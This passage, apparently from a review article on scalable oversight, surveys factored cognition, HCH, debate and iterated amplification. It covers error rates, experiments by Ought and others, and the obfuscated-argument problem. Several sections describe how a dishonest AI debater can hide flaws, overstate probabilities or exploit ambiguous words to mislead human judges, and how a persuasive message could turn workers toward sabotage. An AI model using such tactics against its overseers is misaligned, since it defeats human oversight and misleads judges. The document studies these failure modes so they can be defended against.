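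People can also mistake a hard question for one that needs no further splitting. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of asking how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether the next model is scheming. Current oversight protocols assume that one person can answer each unsplit question clearly and correctly, but experts are likely to disagree about some of them. Splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that happens in alignment research.

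### Combining the answers

Bowkis and colleagues also imagine ten research papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming. Suppose the developers begin with even odds, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10 per cent chance that this theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence. The chance that the model is scheming is then about 5 per cent. A person who receives ten correct summaries won't notice this higher risk unless the summaries mention the theory.

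Having someone check each pair of papers for connections might not help. A group of papers can be related even when no two of them are, so each person could correctly report that their pair was unrelated.

### Ending the tree safely

Splitting a question into parts ends only if people keep producing simpler questions. Somebody who always asks for the best way to answer the question will never reach one they can answer directly. Christiano suggested counting a subquestion as simpler if nobody could easily guess the original question from it. "When did this happen?" might come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu. If people split each question into 16 parts, each part has to lose about 5 bits of information about the original, so it could have come from at least 32 equally likely questions. Christiano was sure this wasn't the right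 definition and expected to find a better one. It still shows a difficulty, because a subquestion with enough context to be useful may also reveal exactly which question it came from.

Restricting context protects people from what Christiano calls attacks, which are messages that would make them stop cooperating. For example, a clever argument might persuade one copy of him to sabotage the group's work. He hoped people in the tree would see only questions simpler than the simplest attack.

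Developers could test this hope by looking for attacks. Christiano estimated that ten people each writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year, and that a team could test whether 100 million random questions contained an attack. He felt fairly safe relying on people to withstand that many, but not 10³⁰, and didn't know where in between attacks would appear. He also worried about patterns of behaviour that spread through the group and come to pursue aims of their own.

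### How reliable each person has to be

Even people who nearly always do all this may not be reliable enough. Let p be the chance that a person answers or splits a question wrongly, and let n be the number of questions in the tree. If mistakes are independent and any one of them makes the final answer wrong, that answer is right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose each question has two subquestions and the tree has ten levels below the original question. Then the number of questions, n, is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024, or 2,047. If each person is right 99.9 per cent of the time, the whole tree is right only about 13 per cent of the time. For the whole tree to be right 90 per cent of the time, people could make only about one mistake in 19,400 questions.

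Voting greatly reduces errors if people's mistakes are independent. If three people answer each question and each is wrong with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. That is about 3 in a million if each person is right 99.9 per cent of the time. The tree is then right about 99.4 per cent of the time, but needs 6,141 answers instead of 2,047. A tree with 20 levels, like the one for counting primes, contains about 2.1 million questions. With three voters per question it would be right only 0.2 per cent of the time, but with five it would be right about 98 per cent of the time. Voting requires answers that people can compare, and comparing them is harder when three people have split the same question differently.

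Shared mistakes undo most of this gain. Suppose one in ten mistakes is shared by everybody, perhaps because a question depends on a common misconception. With three voters, the ten-level tree is right about 81 per cent of the time, and even a million voters per question couldn't raise this above 82 per cent. If everybody shares every mistake, as copies of one person in HCH might, voting doesn't help and the tree is right 13 per cent of the time.

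The calculation is too harsh where a single mistake doesn't make the answer wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system, Alice, which defends a claim by saying that most of the correct papers in a field support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support the claim. If most of the 99 actually don't, then at least 17 of those 66 must be wrong, so a second system, Bob, can check one of the 66 at random and have at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error. But if Alice claims only 50 supporting papers, a single wrong one could overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

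Their protocol therefore lets Bob win by showing that Alice's split is too sensitive to small errors. They measure this sensitivity with a number, ρ, which is about 4 when Alice claims 66 papers and 50 when Alice claims 50. If ρ is at most 4 at every level, Bob can follow a random path down through three levels and have at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching an error. With 300 such attempts, Bob would have about a 99 per cent chance of finding one, although the full tree has 970,299 leaves. In general, the number of attempts grows as ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only to get answers. The protocol makes trees of fuzzy evidence much easier to check, but it relies on the human answers at the leaves being correct.

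### Mistakes that everybody makes

Asking again or asking somebody else will usually reveal a person's random errors. A systematic error comes back each time, so overseers have to find a different question that avoids it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can lead to such systematic errors.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving considers judges who are wrong on at most a small share of questions, ε, when nobody knows which ones. Alice defends a statement and Bob argues against it. Bob may mark up to a share ε of all questions as ones where the judge shouldn't be trusted, and he then decides the judge's answers to them. Suppose ε is 1 in 1,000 and Alice recommends eye surgery. If questions about corneal thickness are rare enough, Bob can mark all of them and choose the answers that hurt Alice most.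 Alice then needs an argument that doesn't depend on corneal thickness. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if some argument for the statement would hold up even if the judge were wrong on any ε of the questions.

Bob can't write out a list that covers every possible question. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob before the debate and asking it, question by question, whether to distrust the judge. Developers could sample questions to check that the copy doesn't say to distrust the judge on too many. The copy would need to have thought through a great deal in advance, which Irving acknowledges could be very hard.

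The rule also depends on which questions count towards ε. People might be wrong on only 1 in 1,000 of the questions they usually receive, but trained debaters could steer them towards strange questions that they nearly always get wrong. Developers can measure ε on questions recorded from debates, but they would then have to assume that people rarely get these stranger questions wrong.

It is also unclear how to choose ε. A reader asked how anyone could measure ε for questions without known answers, and worried that Bob could mark everything relevant to a narrow question, leaving Alice with no argument. One reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time could check some answers. Another was to raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. The second method sets ε by how much caution still allows useful work, which may be less caution than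 developers need.

Irving has also pointed out that human bias could make the answers unsafe even if people worked through every branch of the tree. In that case, no shortcut through the tree, including debate, would be enough by itself. He was especially worried about using oversight methods for automated safety research, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

Wrong verdicts during training can cause a much larger number of mistakes. Lechner and colleagues proved that, for any number d greater than 1, there are problems that the best learner can master after d mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts on these problems, every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to d × k. With d at 20, a hundred wrong verdicts could lead to roughly 2,000 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner is told the right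 answer after each attempt, its error rate can eventually fall to roughly the rate of wrong feedback. The proof concerns worst cases, so it doesn't show how often real training would produce this many mistakes.

### Demski's argument for debate without trees

Demski wanted a reason to trust debate that didn't depend on every question having a tree that people can check. Demski starts from Stuart Armstrong's hypothesis that if an outcome would violate a person's values, there is always a way to explain to them why. Demski calls such an explanation a defeater, and assumes that every bad argument has one, including every bad defeater. Demski argues that it is hard to say what it would mean for an argument to be bad in a way that nobody could explain.

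In Demski's version of debate, the judge scores each reply as it comes, assuming nobody will refute it. Suppose someone asks what to do with $100 they found. One AI system suggests buying a kitten. Another objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests buying doughnuts for colleagues. The first answers that a friend could take the kitten and the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat doughnuts. When a reply seems decisive, the side that gave it earns 1 point and the other side loses 2. Either side can concede without losing any more points, so a debater with no honest reply left does better to concede than to give a false one that the other side will refute.

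This argument allows for judges' mistakes and relies on further replies to correct them, but its conclusion is weaker than that of the 2018 theory of debate. Demski expected it to work for answers that people can check once they see them, such as a short route for a travelling salesman, but not necessarily for answers that depend on an enormous tree.

Shah objected that a debater might open with a lie and get away with it. An opponent who exposes the lie gains 1 point but loses 2 if the liar then produces a convincing false reply. Exposing the lie is therefore worthwhile only if the refutation is more than twice as likely to succeed as to draw such a reply. In the worst case, every argument has a convincing reply, including the honest ones. Shah argued that no scoring rule could then single out honest arguments, because nothing in the game would distinguish them from dishonest ones.

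Demski agreed, and conceded that the unequal scoring helped only under rather strange assumptions. Demski then suggested that convincing lies might always exist but be harder to find in training than honest replies. It would be hard to be confident of that, and Demski became somewhat less convinced by debate.

Shah also qualified his argument that Demski's assumption about defeaters implied weak factored cognition. He had reasoned that the tree for an answer could ask for its best defeater, then for the best defeater of that, and so on. Demski asked what such a tree would look like for the question of what Plato ate for lunch two days before he met Socrates. If Plato ate fish, "fish" is the correct answer, but no argument available now could establish it. Shah replied that overseers should want the system to answer that nobody can know. Demski then raised problems that HCH might solve through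 a huge tree, though a debater might be unable to give the judge enough reason to believe the answer. Shah eventually conceded that he had been counting an answer as correct only if some line of argument for it ended without a defeater. Under the usual meaning of "correct", Demski's assumption did not imply weak factored cognition.

Demski's approach therefore doesn't assume that a tree exists, but it requires other assumptions about how easily debaters can find and refute lies. Another participant pointed out that judges must also be able to see that an explanation of a flaw applies to the argument they are judging. Armstrong's hypothesis is only that an explanation exists.

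### What would show that the strong version is true or false

Taken literally, both versions of factored cognition are false, because no tree of subquestions can answer some questions, such as what Plato ate for lunch on a given day. A more useful version of the strong claim covers only questions that the overseen system can answer, and gives people resources that grow with the system's, as Christiano's definition of universality does. This version still covers an unlimited number of questions, so no experiment could prove it.

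Experiments could still show where people fail. Researchers could give people a hard exercise from a textbook they have never read, allow each person 30 minutes, and have them pass subquestions to others. A separate group could work on the same exercise using splits prepared by an expert. If people succeed with their own splits, the strong version holds for that exercise. If they succeed only with the expert's splits, the difficulty lies in finding splits, which favors debate over HCH. If both groups fail, the exercise may have no tree that people can check, or it may have one that the expert didn't find.

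Failure by 20 people would be weak evidence about a tree that might need thousands. Stronger evidence against the strong version would be that adding people and levels stopped improving the results even though people were answering the individual questions correctly. Steady improvement as trees grew, including in subjects where experts rely on intuition, would support it if people didn't make more mistakes in deeper trees. Researchers would also have to measure how often people make the same mistake, because an average error rate doesn't show whether voting will help.

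Bowkis and colleagues recommend testing oversight on tasks that experts can judge but other people can't, and on research problems solved after the model's training data ends. Both kinds have known answers, so researchers can tell when a tree has failed. For questions nobody has answered, they would have to extrapolate from the trend.

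## Evidence on whether hard problems can be split

Critics of factorised oversight argue mainly from how people learn and how organisations work. Since 2018, researchers have also run experiments in which people or AI systems divide up a task. In 2026, a team of AI agents divided up the work of putting a famous mathematical proof into a form that a computer could check.

### Ideas that take more than a day to learn

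In the 2018 exchange published by MIRI, Yudkowsky doubted that people who each work for one day could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks. He chose this example because he knew of no everyday comparison that explains the method well enough for someone to use it. Acceleration can help somebody understand a second derivative, which is how fast a rate of change is changing. But for a network with a million adjustable numbers, the full table of second derivatives has a trillion entries, and the method uses information from the table without writing it out. Even if a good comparison existed, Yudkowsky thought, somebody who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to think of it.

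People in the tree can leave notes, but their successors need time to read them. Suppose each discovery takes an hour to learn and everyone works for eight hours. After eight discoveries, a newcomer who needs all of them has no time left to make a ninth. The group can continue only if most tasks depend on only a few earlier discoveries, or if somebody finds quicker ways to teach them. Both happen in ordinary science, but scientists have careers much longer than a day.

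The limit was one day because developers can collect many training examples of what a person does in a day, but few of what a person does in a month. Yudkowsky believed that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do good work, so his objection was largely to dividing the work among people with so little time.

He also doubted that a tree could keep improving without an outside test of its answers. Suppose a Go program chooses better moves the longer it runs, but only up to a certain level. Developers could train a second program to reach the first one's conclusions immediately and continue from there, but it would have no way to check whether further computation improved its moves. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players, could keep improving because the rules of Go determine who has won. On most questions, the people in a tree have only their own judgement to rely on.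 Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected that to be good enough.

### Lessons from companies

In 2022 Wentworth argued that anyone who had worked in a company of more than a dozen people would know that people are bad at splitting up intellectual work. The essay was deliberately one-sided, and Wentworth warned that it was harsher than a considered view would be. Wentworth described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy and argued that real bureaucracies work badly because coordinating people is difficult, even though most people in them are decent and trying to help.

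One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner and a lawyer who draw up a contract together. The owner knows what the contract should achieve but not the law, and the lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants. Wentworth expects that an owner with legal expertise would write a much better contract alone than the two would together, although people have had centuries and strong financial reasons to close that gap. Overseers are in a similar position to the owner, since they know what they want and the AI system knows the subject.

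Wentworth accepts that people split some problems well. Production lines divide up manufacturing, and competitive markets divide up much of the economy. But solving alignment means solving many subproblems, and the plan fails if people can't split even one of them. If there were 500 subproblems and people had a 99.5 per cent chance of being able to split each one, their chance of splitting all 500 would be only about 8 per cent. Voting would not help, because it corrects random mistakes, and being unable to split a problem isn't a random mistake. The calculation is too pessimistic if people can find another route to the solution, or if one person can solve the unsplittable part alone.

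A reader objected that large companies regularly do things no individual could. Wentworth answered that a hundred people can of course do more in a month than one person can, but factorised oversight has a harder requirement: they must succeed without any one of them doing a large part of the work. The reader then wondered whether large companies exist only where problems can be split, since otherwise they would have no reason to hire so many people. If so, their success shows that many valuable problems can be split, but not that alignment is one of them.

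Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who had worked on engineering teams, doubted that hard problems can be split among people who each understand only their own part. Ten engineers can design a better device than any one of them could, but in his experience they have to explain things to one another constantly until they understand much of the same material. The best solution to a problem with a laser may be to change an algorithm, which an engineer who knew only about lasers would miss. A problem with a chip may disappear once somebody realises that users need something slightly different. Byrnes expected a project to collapse if a hundred people, each with a tenth of the time, replaced the ten engineers.

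Meetings help people share what they know because anyone can interrupt. When a colleague proposes an idea, somebody who tried it last week can explain why it failed. When a problem is split into a tree of questions, each person answers a question and leaves, so the colleague learns about the failure only if somebody thinks to ask.

### How a tree of AI workers would differ

Rohin Shah thought these comparisons missed several advantages of a tree made of AI workers. Developers could use the same model in every position, so they would have to work out only once how the workers should cooperate, whereas a company has to teach its procedures to each employee. The tree could also be far larger than any company. After 100 rounds of amplification with two subquestions each, it would approximate a group of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, workers. It would also be free of the rules that outsiders impose on large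 organisations.

Wentworth accepted that a shared procedure could help, but said researchers should already be testing this with people if the plan depended on it. He added that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and he saw no reason to expect that trend to reverse at 10³⁰ workers. Shah agreed that size is an advantage only if each larger group does at least slightly better than the one before, and he was fairly confident that small teams do better than individuals.

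Wei Dai pointed out that economists usually explain the inefficiencies of firms and markets by assuming that people have different interests, and that most of these inefficiencies disappear from their models without that assumption. Copies of one person who all want to answer the same question might therefore avoid much of what goes wrong in companies. Dai was sceptical of HCH for other reasons, but thought Wentworth hadn't explained why shared aims and unlimited free labour would not be enough.

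Wentworth had worked at start-ups where about 20 people broadly wanted the same thing and still had plenty of coordination problems. Another participant described a shared house early in the covid pandemic, where housemates who trusted one another spent hours every week negotiating rules. They saved most of that time by charging each person a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance they took of catching covid. The charge worked because nobody could easily tell how much an outing was worth to someone else. Dai replied that a tree with unlimited labour could do such detailed work. That answers the objection about the amount of work, but people in the tree would still have to recognise which information others needed.

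Even people with the same aims can spread persuasive mistakes. Wentworth imagined somebody far down the tree who ignores their question and writes instead that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is convincing, each reader passes it on. Over 20 levels, a false message that half of its readers pass on reaches the top about once in a million times, but one that convinces 95 per cent of them gets there 36 per cent of the time. A huge tree will produce some very convincing falsehoods by chance, and those are the ones the person at the top is most likely to see. Wentworth added that people tend to unintentionally leave out evidence against their own answers, which makes the answers more convincing.

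Shah thought this could become a major problem, but saw little real-world evidence that it is enough on its own to make teams not worthwhile. Wentworth was much more optimistic about a tree whose members could run experiments, because an experiment can contradict a convincing argument.

### Programmers working in relay

Ought tested splitting up programming problems between September and November 2018. It recruited 103 volunteers to work on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require mathematics and a computer program. One simple problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each volunteer had ten minutes, then passed a shared document and the code to someone who had not seen the problem.

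The players started 40 problems and solved four, in 48 hours of total work. Ought estimated that one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay teams averaged 72 minutes per problem, so many of them stopped before using much more time than one person might need. Their failures are therefore weaker evidence against splitting problems than the total of four suggests.

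In one of the longer attempts, a chain of 41 players spent nearly seven hours on a problem about numbers whose neighbouring digits differ by one. They made substantial progress, but one line of their code still contained a bug when the last player finished. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, which was hard to do in the ten minutes each player had.

A participant recalled opening ten-page documents that listed everything people had tried, with no clear next step. In a few cases, reading them took the whole turn. The participant made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Wentworth heard from another participant that one person, usually the same one, would eventually ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. If so, the successes don't show that hard problems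 can be split.

The result does little to settle the argument, because both sides expected it. Before anyone had played, Shah predicted that one of the problems would take about 1,500 ten-minute turns, more than 50 times as long as he would need alone. He later said he would have been much more optimistic about 30-minute turns. Ought noted that its players were inexperienced and might have developed better strategies with practice. The players also worked one after another rather than in a tree, so each inherited the notes of everyone before them instead of receiving a small question.

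### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought (2020) next tested whether people could check trees that somebody else had built. An expert read a film review by the critic Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that the expert was at least 90 per cent sure was either true or false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. Another expert added quotations that undermined the argument. At least four judges then rated each step without seeing the others, and a claim passed only if every step passed.

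Judges who saw only the claims did no better than chance. When judges saw the full trees, which averaged about four steps, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only 1 of 25 false ones, so it was right 69 per cent of the time. However, the researchers chose the rule for combining the ratings after seeing the results, and two other reasonable rules were right only 59 and 55 per cent of the time. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

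Some claims failed because the evidence could not fit into one step. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations, which called the characters "kids" and "brats", sounded convincing. The rest of the review showed that the characters were adults, partly by mentioning that one was a college graduate, but the second expert could not easily show this with a short quotation. In another review, a whole paragraph conveyed that a film was good but no single sentence did, so a true claim was hard to support.

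Judges were also bad at noticing missing evidence. Under one rule, the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases judges had missed that an important part of the claim had no support. For example, one false claim was that a reviewer was glad a banned film's political statements were spreading. Its four subclaims established only that the reviewer was glad the film was spreading and that the film made political statements. The reviewer was actually pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history.

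These judges did not have to split the problems themselves, so their mistakes are evidence against even the weak version of factored cognition, at least for untrained people and small trees. Ought expected deeper trees, simpler steps and written rebuttals to help. The experiment did not show that two levels of support worked better than one, so it provides no evidence that accuracy keeps rising as trees grow.

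### Splits that developers chose in advance

Language models soon made larger trees practical. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise novels that were too long for it to read at once. A simple program cut each book into passages, and the model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. People trained the model by writing and comparing summaries of these small pieces. Having them read whole books would have made each example more than 50 times as expensive.

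The researchers tested the model on the 40 most popular books of 2020 and had people who had read each book rate the summaries. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, as did some human summaries. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than people's, and many read like lists of events. Summaries of whole books got lower ratings than the work on any of the smaller tasks, because mistakes accumulated from one level of summary to the next.

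Some of the mistakes came from the split itself. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the main character's hand for a dance. The model saw only that passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". Wu and colleagues also expected problems when love or resentment grows slowly and each sign of it is too small to include in a chapter summary. The final summary could then miss one of the book's main themes even if every chapter summary was good.

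Ought tried a more flexible approach in *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023). The developers began with a simple split, found the step where a language model went wrong, and divided that step further or changed its instructions. For example, to find out which placebo a medical trial used, the model might first look for the relevant section of the paper and then extract the answer. If it went wrong because the paper described several experiments, the developers could have it list the experiments first. On papers set aside for testing, this method raised accuracy on the placebo question from 25 to 65 per cent. Accuracy also rose from 53 to 70 per cent in judging whether participants had followed their treatment, and from 38 to 69 per cent on questions about language research.

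These are large gains, but the developers designed the splits and always had the correct answers, so they could see which steps needed work. Overseers of a more capable system would not have those answers. Reppert and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that when models answered every part of a compound question correctly, they still got the whole question wrong about 40 per cent of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced these errors, so some of the difficulty lay in combining answers they already had.

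### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows how reliable a split task can become when somebody supplies a good plan. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, it takes at least 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Language models working alone had gone wrong after at most a few hundred moves.

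Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate copy of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from OpenAI. Each copy saw a general strategy, the position of the discs and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. Further copies answered the same question until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, there is only one plausible wrong answer and the winner needs a lead of k votes, then the right answer wins with probability

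1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Suppose each vote is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Without voting, the million moves would contain about 1,050 mistakes. Requiring a lead of three votes cuts the chance of a mistake to about one in a billion per move, so the whole solution is right about 99.9 per cent of the time. If each vote is right only 99 per cent of the time, the whole solution has a 34 per cent chance of being right with a lead of three and a 99 per cent chance with a lead of four. The necessary lead grows slowly because each vote added to it makes a mistake many times less likely.

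The system solved the puzzle without error. Its success depended on different copies of the model making different mistakes. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. In the full run, though, a few moves were much harder than the rest, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced shared mistakes by discarding answers that were very long or badly formatted, because such answers often came from confused reasoning.

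This is strong evidence that tiny steps and voting can carry out an enormous plan. But the copies did not need to discover the plan, and each could do its part without understanding why the strategy worked. Yudkowsky had already granted that people could follow a procedure in this way. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one. They say the central open question is whether some important problems have no suitable split, or none that anyone could feasibly find. They had promising early results with a version that did its own splitting of long multiplications, but multiplication has well-known methods for dividing the work.

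### Mathematics that a computer can check

In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor had proved it in the 1990s, but they wrote for mathematicians, who can fill in obvious steps and rely on centuries of published results. Lean, the program that checked the new proof, needs every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* notes that people expected converting the proof to take years, but the agents took 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, their proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and leaves no step unproved.

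The agents organised their work as a tree. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes Prove2Me, a platform its members helped build, which links each mathematical statement to the ones its proof depends on. This lets many agents work on different branches at once. The finished proof used 29,500 intermediate theorems and ran to 13 million lines of code. Somebody who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 450 days to read it.

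In Lean, a bad split can't lead to a false theorem being accepted. Suppose an agent wants to prove A and proposes that A follows from B and C. Lean can check that step before anyone has proved B or C, and other agents can then work on those without knowing what they are for. If B is false, nobody will be able to prove it and that branch will stay unfinished, and if B is true but useless, the agents will only have wasted time. People still have to check that the top statement and its definitions mean what they intended, but they don't have to judge the 29,500 statements below it. Ought's judges had no such protection, because a claim about a film could seem to follow from its subclaims when it didn't.

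The project shows that AI systems can coordinate a very large body of reasoning when a computer checks each step. It is weaker evidence about how well people can split problems, because AI did much of the splitting and a computer did the checking. The published proof already contained the main ideas, so the agents did not have to find them. They also began with far more mathematical knowledge than Yudkowsky's workers, who learn algebra in a day. Wentworth was already more optimistic about splitting mathematics than about splitting anything that involves the real world, so success in mathematics doesn't refute his view.

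Someone who sees the proof checker Lean accept a proof knows that the theorem is true, but may have no idea why. Nothing like Lean can check a plan for aligning the next AI system, so overseers who understood the plan that poorly would not know whether it worked.

### An experiment that could separate the two sides

A small group's failure would not persuade Shah, who never expected a few people with limited time to solve hard textbook exercises without further help. Ought had hoped to add such help by automating some of the splitting or reusing strategies that had worked before. Wentworth would discount success on a problem with an obvious split. A better test would give thousands of workers questions that experts can answer but no program can check.

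Weak AI models could make that affordable. Trees of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 copies of a weaker model would judge a strong model's answers to recently settled scientific questions, with each copy seeing only a small part of the problem. Some trees would choose how to split the problem, and others would use splits chosen by the strong model. A single copy of the weaker model would get as much computing time as the largest tree, to show whether splitting helps more than longer thinking. Small teams of people would do some of the same tasks, to show whether people and the weaker model fail in similar ways.

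If the trees that chose their own splits kept improving until they judged answers as well as experts, Wentworth's objection would be much less convincing, at least for those subjects. If they stopped improving before then while still answering most subquestions correctly, that would support Byrnes's view that important information gets lost between the parts.

Researchers could use the same trees to test how mistakes spread, by inserting a convincing falsehood near the bottom of each and recording how often it reached the top. If workers in larger trees passed on more of these falsehoods than they caught, adding workers would make the trees' judgements less reliable, even though every worker wanted to get the answer right.

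## Whether false arguments contain flaws that can be found

Anthropic's agents could rely on their proof because a computer checked every step. Debate is for arguments too long to check that way. An opponent points the judge to a faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. In the 2018 example of counting primes, the opponent always knew which half of the range contained the error. But an opponent may know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument for it goes wrong, and then the judge has no step to check. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that dishonest debaters could often create this situation on purpose.

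### Debates between people about physics

Barnes and Christiano tested whether laypeople could judge debates about physics problems that were too hard for them. The problems involved things like icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. Many of the judges they first hired online were inattentive or reasoned poorly, so they then accepted only people who answered all five questions in a reasoning test correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

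New rules could block several tactics that dishonest debaters used. Some debaters avoided precise answers, so the rules made each side list its claims and its objections to the other side's claims. The next round dealt with one of those objections. Other debaters made only true claims that together gave a false impression. Under the new rules, the honest debater could argue about whether the claims supported the answer, instead of having to attack one of them.

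A debater could also use an ambiguous word and choose its meaning later. If the debater is an AI, developers could save a copy of it when it uses the word and question the copy later, without telling it what was said afterward. If the debater is a person, a teammate who has seen the debate only up to that point could answer instead.

A dishonest debater can also win by overstating a probability. Suppose an honest debater correctly gives a claim a 98 per cent chance of being true, and a dishonest one gives it 99.99 per cent. If the judge rewards whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore used a scoring rule that penalises confident mistakes so heavily that the honest estimate scores better on average.

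### Arguments with one hidden flaw

None of these rules stopped obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments that reach a false conclusion through mistakes neither debater can find. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so they know there is a mistake. But there are so few mistakes among so many steps that they are unlikely to find one.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody had found those primes by 2020, but people knew the number wasn't prime, because a computer can show this without finding a factor. For example, if n is an odd prime, then 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. Since 2¹⁴ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 15, 15 isn't prime, although the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 3 and 5.

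Suppose a dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 is prime. A number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the debater picks a number X and claims that there is no such factor below X and none between X and the square root. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but doesn't know which. If it could always tell, it could keep halving the range and find the factor in about a thousand rounds. If it guesses, the dishonest debater splits the chosen range again. After ten rounds the judge is looking at one of 1,024 ranges, which probably doesn't contain the factor.

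The honest debater can offer a proof that the primality test works. But the dishonest debater can reply that some step of the proof must be wrong, without saying which, as the honest debater did about the two ranges. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this particular trick to work in a real debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that finding a mistake in the proof would be much easier than factoring the number, so failing to find a mistake is stronger evidence than failing to find a factor.

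A similar method works for any false statement F. The debater picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and claims both A and "A implies F". If A is true, "A implies F" is false, and if A is false, the first claim is false. So exactly one claim is false, and nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. The debater can split each claim in the same way. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, of which one is false.

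Suppose a dishonest argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and the judge checks 20 at random. The judge finds the false step 2 per cent of the time. In the other 98 per cent of cases, every step the judge checks is correct, as it would be in an honest argument. If the judge initially thought the argument was equally likely to be honest or dishonest, their confidence that it is honest should rise only from 50 to 50.5 per cent after it passes.

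The physics debates had the same problem. Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they studied, and honest arguments could also be long and fragile. Two trees that broke honest arguments into smaller questions each had around 30 questions while less than half complete. At the leaves, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most about 4 percentage points, so a judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to favour the honest side.

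A reader suggested that the honest debater should start a new debate about whether the argument looked obfuscated. The reply was that an expert's reasons for suspicion may be hard to defend. For example, a physicist who has solved many problems may feel that one approach will get messy, but be unable to prove this to a judge without that experience.

### What debaters know but cannot show

The theory that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with limited power can establish only what they could verify with that power. This shrinks the class of problems debate can settle from PSPACE to MA, in which one party can write out a proof of manageable length and another can check it quickly, with some help from random choices.

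This still allows arguments far longer than a person could read. If debaters can examine a million steps, they can defend an argument of about that length, or a longer one that would fail only if it contained many errors. But they can't defend an argument of 10³⁰ steps merely because a person could check each one. Debate therefore needs more than weak factored cognition, the assumption that a person could verify every step of some tree. The debaters must also be able to find the faulty steps.

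Experts often know things they can't lay out in this way. An experienced engineer may be right to be 90 per cent sure that a bridge design will fail, but unable to write an argument that makes a layperson equally confident. The engineer thinks with concepts that the layperson lacks, and an explanation without them may be enormously longer. The engineer may also trust those concepts because they gave the right answers for hundreds of earlier bridges, not because of any proof. If someone presents a long argument in layperson's terms that the bridge is safe, the engineer's concepts may not help find the mistake, because the argument doesn't follow the way the engineer thinks.

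Iterated amplification has a similar weakness. A person might split a question in a way that looks sensible but produces subquestions the model can't answer, and the final answer could then be wrong. Nobody could tell this tree of subquestions from a good one without working through all of it.

### Writing out the whole argument

One way to avoid hidden flaws is to consider only arguments that the debaters can examine in full, as *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) does. The paper considers a task that people can describe as a program with T steps, some of which require a human judgement. One debater runs the program and reports the result. The other has run it too, so it can ask about the program's state halfway through and say which half contains a mistake. As in the counting of primes, the debaters keep halving the dispute until the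 judge has only one step to check.

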